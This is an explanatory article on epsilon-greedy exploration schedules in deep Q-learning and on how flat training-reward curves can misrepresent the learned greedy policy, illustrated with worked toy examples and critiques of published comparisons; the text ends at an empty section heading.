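# Exploration decay and plateaus in deep reinforcement learning: what a flat reward curve shows about the learned policy

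## What is epsilon-greedy exploration, and what does a reward curve measure?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a warehouse or a simulated robot. During training, many agents deliberately take some actions at random, because an agent that only repeats what has worked so far may never find anything better. Training usually starts with a lot of randomness and reduces it over time. Researchers track progress by plotting the reward per episode, which typically climbs and then goes flat. Whether the flat part proves that the agent has learned a good way to act, as researchers often assume, depends on how the random actions work and exactly what the plot averages.

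### A pole on a cart

*Reinforcement Learning (DQN) Tutorial* (Paszke and Towers, 2017) teaches the basics with cart-pole, a small game in which the agent has to keep a pole upright on a cart. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right. At every time step it observes the state, which consists of four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole. Each step brings a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

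The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. In cart-pole, the return is the number of steps the agent survived, and a perfect score is 500. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. One simple but not very good policy is to push right whenever the pole leans right.

Researchers plot the plain sum of rewards, but most learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when episodes can go on forever, and it gives less weight to distant rewards, which are harder to predict. (Many textbooks call the discounted sum the "return" too.) Paszke and Towers set γ to 0.99, so the discounted sum from the start of a perfect 500-step episode is about 99.3, and that of a 200-step episode is about 86.6. The shorter episode's plain return is 60 percent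 lower, but its discounted sum is only about 13 percent lower.

An action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted future reward from taking action a in state s. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. If pushing left has a value of 60 and pushing right has a value of 72, it pushes right. The greedy policy would be the best possible policy if the estimates exactly matched the true values under optimal play, which is why the field puts so much effort into estimating them.

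Q-learning is the classic way to get the estimates. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in a new state s′. It then corrects the old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the old estimate is 72, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is 80 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2, the error is 8.2, and the estimate moves to 72.82.

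This rule updates only the value of the action the agent took, so an action it never tries keeps its initial value. The rule also uses the best next action, whether or not the agent then takes it, so the agent can learn about its greedy policy while acting partly at random.

A table of Q-values works when there are few states, but cart-pole's four numbers vary continuously, and a video game has more possible screens than a table could list. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a value for each action. It also uses a replay buffer and a target network to keep learning stable. The replay buffer stores recent experience, and the network trains on random samples from it because consecutive steps of a game are too similar to make good training data. Paszke and Towers keep the last 10,000 steps and draw 128 at a time. The target network is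 a second copy of the network that changes more slowly and supplies the values of the next state. Without it, each update would also change the target the network is trained to match.

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues made the deep Q-network famous by training it on Atari video games. Many later projects took their exploration method from this paper.

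### Acting at random some of the time

That way is epsilon-greedy exploration. At each step the agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability epsilon (ε), and otherwise takes the greedy action. Since the random draw can land on the greedy action as well, the probabilities with A available actions, as *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives them, are

greedy action: 1 − ε + ε/A
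each other action: ε/A

If the random action can be any action, including the greedy one, a cart-pole agent with two actions and an epsilon of 0.1 takes the greedy action 95 percent of the time. An Atari agent with the full set of 18 joystick actions takes it about 90.6 percent of the time. In the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the random action is always one of the others, so the agent takes the greedy action exactly 90 percent of the time. In cart-pole, this doubles the share of non-greedy pushes from 5 to 10 percent at the same epsilon.

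The agent collects training data with its behaviour policy, which mixes greedy and random actions. This differs from the greedy policy, which is usually what people mean by the learned policy.

Epsilon-greedy looks crude, and Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, ask why researchers kept relying on it when more sophisticated methods existed. Part of their answer is that those methods often do worse outside the few tasks they were designed for. Epsilon-greedy assumes almost nothing about the task, and its exploration rule does not depend on how well learning is going. In principle, it also guarantees coverage, which is how much of the set of relevant states and actions appears in the training data, because every sequence of actions has a nonzero probability. The guarantee is weak, though, because some sequences are extremely unlikely. In cart-pole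 with an epsilon of 0.1, the chance of ten non-greedy pushes in a row is about one in ten trillion.

Most projects change epsilon during training. The exploration schedule is the rule that sets epsilon at each point, and the floor is the lowest value in the schedule, held until training ends. Mnih and colleagues lowered epsilon linearly from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first million frames and left it there. The group's earlier paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), uses the same schedule in a run of 10 million frames.

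The Atari agent chooses an action only once every few frames and repeats it in between, so it acts on fewer frames than the game produces. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a research framework for such agents, counts the game's own frames and lists the original deep Q-network's epsilon decay as lasting 4 million. Runs for comparison with the 2015 results usually last 200 million frames by the same count, so epsilon decays during the first 2 percent of training and then stays constant. Several successors of the network kept a short decay and lowered epsilon's minimum to 0.01.

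The straight-line schedule is the linear form. The other common form is exponential:

ε(t) = floor + (start − floor) · e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of steps or episodes, and λ (lambda) is the decay rate. Epsilon falls quickly at first, then more slowly. Paszke and Towers start at 0.9 with a floor of 0.01 and a λ of 1/2500 per step, so epsilon is roughly 0.34 after 2,500 steps and 0.026 after 10,000. A simpler variant multiplies epsilon by a constant just below 1 after every episode until it reaches the floor.

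Epsilon-greedy remains in everyday use, above all where people apply reinforcement learning to practical problems with a limited menu of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) calls it a popular choice for deep Q-learning. The schedules in recent work differ enormously, though:

- For a children's heart-ultrasound clinic, *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) multiplies epsilon by 0.9995 per episode. It reaches the floor of 0.01 around episode 9,200 of 30,000.
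- For wireless networks, *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) compares linear schedules from 1.0 to 0.05 that take up between 90 and 99 percent of training.
- For a robot that assists people with dementia, *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) pairs ordinary Q-learning with a constant epsilon of 0.1 in one version and an exponential decay towards 0.03 in the other.
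- Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn*, part of a widely used open-source library, has a linear default from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first tenth of training.

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the reward curve stays nearly flat. It can occur long after epsilon has settled in one project and while epsilon is still dropping in another. Readers can tell which only if the plot also shows epsilon.

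### What the curve averages

A reward curve plots the average return per episode, usually smoothed, against training steps or episodes. The returns normally come from the training episodes themselves, so the curve reflects the performance of the behaviour policy, including its random actions. Stable-Baselines3, for example, records the mean return of the last 100 training episodes and logs the current epsilon separately (*Logger*).

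The gap between training and evaluation scores depends on epsilon. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* warns that the training curve underestimates the agent's true performance, and advises periodically testing the agent for about 5 to 20 episodes in a separate copy of the environment. *Dopamine*, however, reports hardly any difference between training and evaluation scores and uses training curves. The two are compatible because *Dopamine* compared an epsilon of 0.01 in training with 0.001 in evaluation, while the Stable-Baselines3 default never goes below 0.05.

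Smoothing also makes it harder to judge a single policy from the curve. The network changes between episodes and often within them, so a 100-episode average mixes the scores of 100 or more successive policies. If a cart-pole agent scores 500 in 99 episodes and then drops the pole after 10 steps, the average falls only to 495.1. A lasting change in performance takes 100 episodes to show in full. In cart-pole, the window also covers more steps as the agent improves, from 2,000 when a beginner's episodes last about 20 steps each to 50,000 when every episode is perfect.

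Other projects smooth differently. *Dopamine* averages over blocks of a fixed number of frames. The wireless study uses a moving average of 20 episodes and then averages across seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. Runs with different seeds can end quite differently, so a curve averaged over seeds may not resemble any single run.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* clips rewards during training, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so that the same learning rate can be used for all the games. This means the network can't learn that a 200-point target is worth more than a 10-point one, although the game's score depends on the difference. A curve of game scores and a curve of clipped rewards can diverge for this reason alone.

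The cleaner alternative is to pause learning and test the greedy policy by itself. In the dementia-care study, the researchers extract the current greedy policy once every 30 training episodes, run it 40 times and average the returns. The resulting curve has no exploration noise. This method requires extra episodes, which are easy to run in a simulator but may not be elsewhere, and it doesn't measure how well the agent performs while learning. Most published reward curves are ordinary training curves.

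### Four readings of a flat line

Papers draw conflicting conclusions from plateaus. *DQN-Scheduler* (2026), on assigning software services to cloud servers, takes a consistent average reward as a sign that the agent chooses a nearly optimal solution each time. *R2L* (2025) trains a deep Q-network variant to find routes through a grid of 50 by 50 nodes. It infers from the levelling of episode length and travel time that the Q-values have converged and that the policy is stable and near-optimal. *A Study of Data-driven Methods for Inventory Optimization* (2025) also reports a plateau, from about episode 20 with epsilon at its floor of 0.01, but suggests that the agent may not be learning an optimal policy or that epsilon may have dropped too quickly.

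They can disagree like this because "the agent has converged" can mean at least four things:

- Learning has finished: further training under the same set-up would not raise the reward.
- The policy is near-optimal: no other policy would earn much more on this task.
- The policy has stopped changing: the greedy action in each state stays the same from one update to the next.
- The policy is robust: it keeps performing well when its actions, its starting states or its environment change within a stated range.

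None of these is the same as the average return staying level for a while, and some can be true when others are false. An agent stuck at 200 steps in cart-pole may have a policy that no longer changes but is far from optimal, since the game has a known maximum of 500. A cloud scheduler has no such known maximum. Comparing it with other schedulers, as *DQN-Scheduler* does, can show that it beats them, but not how far it is from the best possible schedule.

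Two agents can have identical reward curves, both at a steady 500, even if one holds the cart near the centre and the other lets it drift sideways by 0.0045 units per step. After 500 steps, the drifting cart has travelled 2.25 units, just inside the limit of 2.4. A single agent could even switch from one behaviour to the other during training without changing its curve. If the game ran for 1,000 steps instead of 500, the drifting cart would cross the limit around step 534, while the centred one would keep going.

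## How does the exploration schedule shape the curve by itself?

Different policies can produce the same curve, as the two cart-pole agents did. A single learned policy that never changes can also produce a rising curve, a falling one, or a plateau at almost any height. This is because the training curve averages the returns of the behaviour policy, which changes whenever epsilon does. How far the curve moves depends on how much a random action reduces the return in the task.

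### A corridor where one mistake is fatal

Suppose an agent must walk down a corridor of 50 steps. At each step it has four actions, only one of which is right. A wrong action ends the episode with a return of 0, and reaching the end gives a return of 1. The greedy policy already picks the right action at every step, and the network's weights are frozen.

With four actions, the agent takes the greedy one with probability 1 − ε + ε/4, or 1 − 0.75ε, and it has to do so 50 times in a row:

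success rate = (1 − 0.75ε)^50

At an epsilon of 0.1, the agent takes the right action at each step 92.5 percent of the time but reaches the end in only about 2 percent of episodes. The success rate rises to about 15 percent at an epsilon of 0.05, 69 percent at 0.01 and 100 percent at 0.

If epsilon falls in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.05, as in the Stable-Baselines3 default, the success rate stays below 1 percent until epsilon reaches about 0.117, 93 percent of the way through the decay. The success rate then climbs to 15 percent and stays there because epsilon has reached its floor. The policy is perfect throughout, but the plot looks like that of an agent that struggled for a long time, suddenly learned something and settled on a mediocre policy. With the floor of 0.1 that Mnih and colleagues used, the same network would level off at 2 percent, and with a floor of 0.01, at 69 percent.

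The schedule also determines when the rise happens. If a schedule starts at 1, has no floor and multiplies epsilon by a constant β (beta) at every step, then ε = β^t after t steps. The time it takes to reach a given epsilon is

t = ln(ε) / ln(β)

With a β of 0.9999, epsilon falls to 0.05 after about 30,000 steps. The corridor agent would succeed half the time after about 40,000 steps, when epsilon has fallen to 0.018. With a β of 0.999, it would reach the same success rate after about 4,000 steps. Someone comparing the two curves could easily conclude that the second agent learned ten times faster.

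Some real schedules keep lowering epsilon for most of training. For Atari games, *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021) uses only random actions for the first 50,000 steps, brings epsilon down to 0.1 by step 1 million, and then lowers it linearly to 0.01 at step 40 million, out of 50 million. The slow decay is meant to keep agents from settling too early on a policy that small changes can't improve. On this schedule, the corridor agent's success rate would rise from 2 percent at step 1 million to 15 percent around step 23 million and 69 percent at step 40 million, then stay flat for the last 10 million steps. Wang and Ueda's agents did learn, but in any game where random actions lower the score, some of the improvement over those 39 million steps would have appeared without learning.

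### A loop that random actions break

Random actions can also rescue a bad policy. Suppose the greedy policy sends an agent back and forth between two places forever. One particular action out of four would take it out of the loop, and from there it reaches the goal easily. The episode ends after 500 steps. The agent takes the escaping action with probability ε/4 at each step, so

escape rate = 1 − (1 − ε/4)^500

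At an epsilon of 0.05, the agent escapes in 99.8 percent of episodes, after an average wait of about 80 steps, so the training curve would show a nearly perfect plateau. At an epsilon of 0, when the agent follows only its greedy policy, it never escapes.

| Epsilon | Success in the corridor | Success in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 69% | 71% |
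| 0.001 | 96% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At an epsilon of 0.01, the two agents earn almost the same training reward, although the corridor agent's greedy policy is perfect and the loop agent's is useless. Training reward can therefore be lower or higher than greedy reward. The Stable-Baselines3 warning that the training curve underestimates an agent's true performance is correct for the corridor but wrong for the loop.

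Both kinds of gap turned up in early work on Atari games. Defazio and Graepel (2014), in *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment*, trained simple linear learners, rather than deep networks, for 5,000 episodes per run and then tested them for another 500. For Q-learning, they switched off the random actions in the test. Scores rose a lot in Seaquest, Assault, Time Pilot and Asterix, and a little in many other games. In Tutankham and Space Invaders they dropped sharply. (About 40 percent of the Q-learning runs diverged, and the comparison leaves those out.)

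Defazio and Graepel suspected that epsilon did little for exploration in these games and mainly added jitter that kept agents from repeating a useless action or running in circles. In Crazy Climber, for example, the player mostly has to keep moving forward but occasionally has to step left or right around an obstacle. A greedy policy that always moves forward gets stuck there, and a random sideways step can free it.

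During training, a deep Q-network agent may also escape a loop when epsilon is zero, because learning updates can change the greedy action in the middle of an episode. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports good scores in many Atari games with no random actions, but notes that an epsilon above zero may help an agent get unstuck in others. Once training ends and the network stops changing, neither learning updates nor random actions vary the agent's behavior.

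### Do schedule comparisons measure the policy?

If epsilon changes the reward curve by itself, comparing schedules by their training reward is risky. A schedule could come last because it produced a worse policy, or because its agent was still taking more random actions when the researchers measured the reward. Two recent comparisons run this risk, to very different degrees.

Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025), in *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, trained deep Q-networks on cart-pole. They decayed epsilon as β^t with several values of β, and also tried linear, logarithmic and inverse schedules and a sinusoidal one, in which epsilon rises and falls with shrinking peaks. They compared the schedules by reward in training episodes and ran no separate greedy tests. Among the exponential schedules, a β of 0.9999 gave the highest reward. Among the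 others, the inverse schedule did best, with nearly 300 of a possible 500 points, and the sinusoidal schedule also beat the linear and logarithmic ones. They suggest that rapid decay is more likely to give good results, but report that results varied substantially between runs.

Perkins and colleagues attribute the low reward at large values of β to the agent choosing random actions too often. This explanation concerns the behaviour policy. With a β of 0.99999, for example, epsilon would still be 0.74 after 30,000 steps, and the reward would be low almost regardless of what the network had learned. Its greedy policy might be bad or the best of all. Their finding that the agent gets stuck with a suboptimal solution at small values of β is better supported. With a β of 0.99, epsilon falls below 0.05 after about 300 steps. From then on the agent acts almost greedily, so a low plateau does point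 to a poor greedy policy.

The horizontal axis also makes agents hard to compare, because the plots show reward per episode, while the t in these schedules must count steps. With a β of 0.9999, one agent passed 200 points before its 300th episode. If t counted episodes, epsilon would still have been 0.97, and an agent that random can't balance a pole for 200 steps. In cart-pole, an agent that balances the pole for longer takes more steps per episode, so its epsilon falls in fewer episodes. Reaching an epsilon of 0.05 would take 1,500 episodes of 20 steps, but only 60 episodes of 500 steps. Two agents with the same schedule can therefore have very different epsilons at episode 200. The better agent also acts randomly less often, which widens its lead.

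Random actions don't explain everything in this comparison, though. The linear schedule reaches an epsilon of zero after 25,000 steps, and the logarithmic one after about 22,000 (assuming a natural logarithm). At step 25,000, an exponential schedule with a β of 0.9999 still has an epsilon of 0.08. If the linear and logarithmic agents earned less from then on, random actions can't have been the cause, because those agents no longer took any.

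The logarithmic schedule's result also fits badly with the idea that rapid decay helps. Its epsilon had fallen to 0.31 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.90 for the exponential schedule and 0.96 for the linear one, but it performed poorly.

The ranking also changed when Perkins and colleagues repeated the experiment with prioritized replay, which draws more often on experiences that the network predicted badly. The linear, logarithmic and sinusoidal schedules each gained about 100 points, while the inverse schedule went from the best result to a very poor one. Because the results vary this much and there were no greedy tests, the study can't establish which schedule produces the best policy.

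The wireless comparison is easier to check. In *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, a base station chooses one of four power levels for each user at every step, which gives 64 possible actions with three users and 1,024 with five. Training lasts 500 episodes of 100 steps each. The paper compares its four linear schedules by the average reward in the last 30 training episodes.

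| Share of training spent on decay | Average epsilon, last 30 episodes | Reward, three users | Reward, five users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.070 | 195.1 ± 19.1 | 303.5 ± 54.0 |
| 98% | 0.063 | 195.8 ± 18.3 | 278.3 ± 62.0 |
| 95% | 0.051 | 195.2 ± 19.6 | 287.3 ± 58.8 |
| 90% | 0.050 | 196.2 ± 18.5 | 293.6 ± 61.6 |

The rewards and their standard deviations across seeds come from the paper. The average epsilons, calculated from the schedules, differ by only 0.02, so the slower schedules had a small disadvantage.

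The size of that handicap is easy to work out, because the signal quality at the next step doesn't depend on the power levels chosen now. A random action can spoil only its own step, and the reward is a simple mixture:

reward = (1 − ε) · greedy reward + ε · random reward

The reward for random play follows from other figures in the paper. With five users, random play achieves a throughput of 3.707 per step and uses 7.5 watts on average. The reward subtracts 0.1 per watt, which leaves 2.957 per step, or about 296 per episode. With three users, the same calculation gives about 177 per episode.

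Solving the mixture for the greedy reward changes each figure by less than 1.5 points. For five users, the corrected values are about 304, 277, 287 and 293, in the same order as before. Random actions therefore had almost no influence on this ranking. They would matter much more for the corridor agent, whose success rate is 7 percent at an epsilon of 0.07 and 15 percent at 0.05.

More seriously, the trained agents did little or no better than random play, which by the same calculation earns about 296 points with five users. Three of the four agents averaged less than that, and the best was only about 8 points ahead. In the paper's separate evaluation, its standard deep Q-network also did slightly worse than random play, with a throughput of 3.66 against 3.71.

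The paper attributes the slowest schedule's lead to better coverage of the 1,024 actions. But the second-slowest schedule came last, which doesn't fit a simple rule that more exploration helps.

The lead may also be chance. The researchers used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several groups differ by more than chance would explain. The difference between schedules was not significant for three users (p = 0.96) but was significant for five (p = 0.002), with a test statistic of 14.7. The text reports ten seeds per schedule, but the table reports five. If each run counts once, the published means and spreads imply a statistic of roughly 0.5 for five runs or 1 for ten, while significance at the usual 5 percent level requires 7.8. Counting the final 30 episodes of each of five runs as 150 independent observations gives a value near 14.7, but the episodes within a run aren't independent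 because they come from nearly the same network.

### Testing at several values of epsilon

Pausing learning and testing the same network at several values of epsilon, including zero, separates the quality of the greedy policy from the effect of random actions. If the score rises as epsilon falls, the random actions were hurting the agent, as in the corridor. If the score drops, the agent depended on them, as in the loop. If it hardly changes, the training curve was a fair guide to the greedy policy, at least over that range of epsilon.

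In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) tested their improved deep Q-network at three values of epsilon on the Atari game Phoenix, where the player has to dodge projectiles by narrow margins. After training, the full agent scored about 94,000 points at an epsilon of 0.03, 194,000 at 0.01 and 330,000 at 0. A variant without one of the network's layers scored 86,000, 171,000 and 406,000. The full agent scored higher in both tests with random actions but lower in the test without them. The two agents' confidence intervals overlap at every setting, so it isn't clear which is better, but a test at a single epsilon would not have shown that the order might depend on epsilon.

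Changing the epsilon used for evaluation can also shape the evaluation curve. Clark and colleagues tested their agents at an epsilon of 0.01 during the first 125 million frames and at 0 after that. The final Phoenix agent scores 70 percent more at 0 than at 0.01, so a jump in its evaluation curve at 125 million frames could come largely from the change in test epsilon.

Most researchers who evaluate separately from training use only one value of epsilon. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes training with random actions and testing at epsilon 0 as common in Q-learning. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) pauses training every 2,000 steps to run 10 episodes without exploration, and plots their returns next to the training returns so readers can see the size and sign of the gap.

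*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trains Atari agents with an epsilon floor of 0.01 and evaluates them at 0.001, for 125,000 steps after every 250,000 steps of training. The paper calls an epsilon of 0.001 near-greedy, and it would be close enough in the corridor, where the success rate is 96 percent. But Clark and colleagues let an Atari episode run for up to 108,000 frames, or 27,000 actions. Over that many actions, the looping agent would escape 99.9 percent of the time even at an epsilon of 0.001, so only a test at exactly zero would reliably reveal the loop.

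When epsilon is zero at test time and the game is deterministic with a fixed start, the agent plays the same episode every time, so 400 test episodes contain no more information than one. Researchers therefore add randomness elsewhere. Wang and Ueda have the agent do nothing for a random 1 to 30 frames at the start of each episode. Clark and colleagues use sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both among the details that can change reported Atari scores, along with episode length and the number of frames per action. A score is hard to interpret without these details and the evaluation epsilon.

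Separate tests also matter when researchers choose which version of a network to keep. Wang and Ueda save a copy every 10,000 steps and shortlist the three with the best training scores, averaged over 40 nearby episodes. They test these three for 400 episodes at an epsilon of 0.01, then test the best for another 400. All three are tested at the same epsilon, but the training scores used for the shortlist were collected at different epsilons. Epsilon falls during most of the run, so later copies collect their scores with fewer random actions. In the corridor, the shortlist would almost certainly come from late in training, even though all the copies are identical.

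Training without random actions is one way to avoid extra test episodes. *NFQ2.0* (2025) compares constant epsilons of 0 and 0.1 on cart-pole and finds no significant difference in learning speed. At an epsilon of 0, each training episode also tests the current greedy policy, which could halve the number of interactions with the system. This works only if the network doesn't change during an episode. The paper limits its finding to training with a shaped reward, which guides the agent towards the goal. If the agent has to find its first reward by acting at random, setting epsilon to zero may leave it with nothing to learn from.

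## What can an agent fail to discover when exploration fades, and does raising it again help?

An agent that already earns some reward can have a similar problem. Once it stops trying the actions that look worse, it collects no more evidence about them, so a wrong estimate of their value can remain uncorrected until training ends. The reward curve goes flat, just as it would if the agent had found the best policy.

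### Two slot machines

Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines at every step. The left machine pays 1 point 50 percent of the time, and the right one does so 60 percent of the time. The agent estimates each machine's value as its average payout so far. It tries each once, and by bad luck the left machine pays and the right one doesn't, which happens 20 percent of the time.

The estimates are now 1 and 0. If epsilon is zero, the agent plays the left machine from then on. The left estimate drops towards 0.5 but never reaches 0, so the agent never tries the right machine again. The reward settles at 0.5 points per step instead of 0.6.

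With a constant epsilon of 0.1, the agent would eventually correct the mistake because it would still play the better machine on 5 percent of its steps, but with a decaying epsilon it may never do so. If epsilon starts at 1, has no floor and is multiplied by β at every step, the agent takes at most 1/(1 − β) random actions on average, however long training lasts. With a β of 0.99, that is 100 random actions, or about 50 per machine. After 50 tries, the better machine's average payout is still 0.5 or lower about 10 percent of the time. With a β of 0.9999, each machine gets about 5,000 random tries, and an error this large is practically impossible.

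### Five right moves in a row

Lock-in gets much worse when a better policy differs from the current one in several steps at once. Suppose a task has two actions and gives a reward only if the agent starts the episode with one particular sequence of five actions. The greedy policy picks the wrong action at each step, so all five correct actions have to be chosen at random. Dabney and colleagues point out that any given sequence of k random actions has probability (ε/A)^k, where A is the number of actions, which is (ε/2)^5 in this example.

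At an epsilon of 1, the agent needs 32 attempts on average to find the sequence. It needs 1,024 at 0.5, 3.2 million at 0.1, and 320 billion at 0.01.

The agent therefore makes nearly all its discoveries early. If epsilon falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.1 over 1,000 episodes, the agent can expect to hit the sequence about six times, with 97 percent of those hits in the first half of the decay. If it then trains for a million more episodes at 0.1, it has a 27 percent chance of finding the sequence again. The early hits may not be enough for the agent to learn the sequence, because Q-learning passes the reward back one step at a time and the replay buffer eventually discards old episodes.

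The reward curve is flat at zero both when an agent never found the sequence and when the task has no reward to find, so the curve alone can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

### What convergence proofs require

An agent with decaying exploration provably ends up with the best policy under certain conditions. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives the classical condition, which requires the agent to try every action infinitely often in every state it keeps returning to, and its policy to become greedy in the limit.

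Q-learning's estimates need only the first part and a suitably shrinking learning rate to converge, because the algorithm learns about the greedy policy even while the agent acts at random. The second part ensures that the agent's behaviour also becomes optimal.

The two parts are in tension, and the common schedules fail to meet at least one of them. A constant floor above zero keeps the agent trying everything, but its behaviour never becomes fully greedy. A linear decay to zero, or an exponential decay without a floor, makes the agent greedy, but the agent takes only a finite number of random actions.

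With a schedule of ε = 1/t, epsilon shrinks to zero but the expected number of random actions still grows without limit. It grows extremely slowly, reaching about 14 after a million steps and 21 after a billion. Real training runs are finite, so even a schedule that satisfies the "infinitely often" condition guarantees little about the final policy.

In a task with many states, t must also count the visits to each state separately. A deep Q-network normally uses one epsilon for all states, so when the agent first reaches a state late in training, it takes random actions there only at the floor rate. The proofs also assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action, which a deep Q-network does not have.

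For slot machines, theory can say more about how fast epsilon should fall. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, studied schedules in which epsilon shrinks in proportion to 1/t. (A "bandit" is a task in which each choice brings an immediate reward and doesn't affect later ones.) They measured success by regret, the total reward the agent loses by not always playing the best machine. Wang and Vinel (2020), in *Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network*, give the schedule as

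ε(t) = min(1, c / (δ² · t))

Here c is a constant and δ (delta) is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Regret grows only logarithmically with this schedule, but it grows in proportion to time if epsilon stays constant, or if epsilon is zero and the agent has an unlucky start. The locked-in agent above loses 0.1 points per step forever, while an agent that knows the better machine but keeps epsilon at 0.1 loses an average of 0.005 points per step.

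Nobody knows δ before training, since training is meant to find the best action. If c is 1, for example, a δ of 0.1 means that the agent should act randomly for 100 steps and reach an epsilon of 0.1 at step 1,000. If δ is really 0.01, the agent should act randomly for 10,000 steps and reach an epsilon of 0.1 at step 100,000. A tenfold error in δ therefore makes the schedule too short or too long by a factor of 100. Che and McInerney (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, cite such unknown differences and unspecified constants as a reason practitioners set exploration rates ad hoc.

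### When simple random actions are enough

Epsilon-greedy does poorly on the five-move task but works well on many others. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) tried to explain which tasks suit it in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They define the myopic exploration gap, α (unrelated to the learning rate). Roughly, the gap is large when small random deviations from a poor policy are enough to reveal a clearly better one. The amount of experience the agent needs grows with 1/α², so halving the gap quadruples that amount.

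The gap depends on the task's dynamics and rewards as well as the exploration method. If the five-move task gave a small reward for each right move, the agent could learn the moves one at a time. At an epsilon of 0.1, it would try the first right move after about 20 attempts, add it to the greedy policy, and then look for the second. If one success is enough to learn a move, the whole sequence would take about 100 attempts instead of 3.2 million.

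The shaped reward in the cart-pole experiments of *NFQ2.0* guides the agent in a similar way. The agent that took no random actions even balanced the pole by far the most steadily late in training.

People can't use the theory to test a flat curve, because computing the gap requires knowing how the environment responds to actions the agent hasn't tried, and that information is missing.

### Holding a random action for several steps

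Dabney and colleagues argue that the main weakness of epsilon-greedy is its lack of persistence. In an open grid where the greedy policy walks straight down, an agent with an epsilon of 0.5 or less almost never leaves a narrow band around that path, because its random steps mostly cancel out. They propose drawing a random duration along with each random action and repeating the action for that long. The probability of a duration of n steps is proportional to 1/n², so most are short but a few are very long.

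Suppose the right sequence in the five-move task is the same action five times. At an epsilon of 0.1, an agent that holds each random action for a randomly drawn number of steps finds it about once in 140 attempts, compared with once in 3.2 million for ordinary epsilon-greedy. If the right sequence alternates between the two actions, the odds fall to about one in 23 million, because the agent has to draw a duration of exactly one step four times in a row. Dabney and colleagues expect the method to do badly in mazes that change direction every few steps, for example, or in grids full of mines.

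They first tested holding actions on four small tasks with rare rewards, and it clearly improved performance on all four. One was a 23-by-23 grid with a single reward on the far side. In another, the agent had to swing a pole up and balance it near the centre before it received any reward.

They then trained agents on 57 Atari games. For R2D2, a strong successor of the deep Q-network, the median score after 30 billion frames rose from 16.4 to 17.8 times the human level. Its shortfall from human performance, a measure that mostly reflects games where exploration is hard, fell from 0.102 to 0.077. RND, a method that gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, often did better on the hard games but lowered the median to 11.1. At least some of R2D2's original plateaus therefore came from what the agent had failed to try.

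### Lowering epsilon only when the reward improves

Ordinary schedules lower epsilon regardless of how well the agent is doing. *RBED* (Maroti, 2019) lowers it only when the agent reaches a reward target, and then raises the target. It was tested on a version of cart-pole with a maximum score of 200, which counts as solved when the average over 100 episodes reaches 195. Epsilon starts at 1 and the target at 0. Each time an episode's return reaches the target, epsilon falls by 1/195 and the target rises by 1, so epsilon is still 0.49 when the target is 100.

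Maroti reports that, over 20 runs with an agent that judges actions by similar past situations, the ability to solve the game within 500 episodes improved by more than 500 percent compared with exponential decay. Exponential decay rarely solved the game, but it was faster when it did.

Cart-pole suits this rule unusually well because the maximum score is known and longer balancing always means a higher return. Maroti acknowledges that the rule is harder to use where rewards don't reflect performance. Even when they do, the rule can go wrong because it uses the return of the behaviour policy, which includes random actions.

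In the corridor from the previous section, even an agent with a perfect greedy policy practically never reaches the end while epsilon is near 1, so a rule that requires a success before lowering epsilon would practically never lower it. In the loop that random actions break, the agent nearly always succeeds at first, so the same rule keeps lowering epsilon. The agent still escapes sometimes at very low values, and each escape allows another cut because the rule depends only on the latest episode. Epsilon could fall to zero, leaving a policy that never escapes.

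A schedule driven by training reward can therefore go wrong where the reward curve is misleading. Basing the schedule on returns from separate greedy tests would fix both of these cases. It wouldn't help the agent with the slot machines, because its greedy return of 0.5 is accurate but contains no information about the other machine.

### Raising epsilon when the agent is stuck

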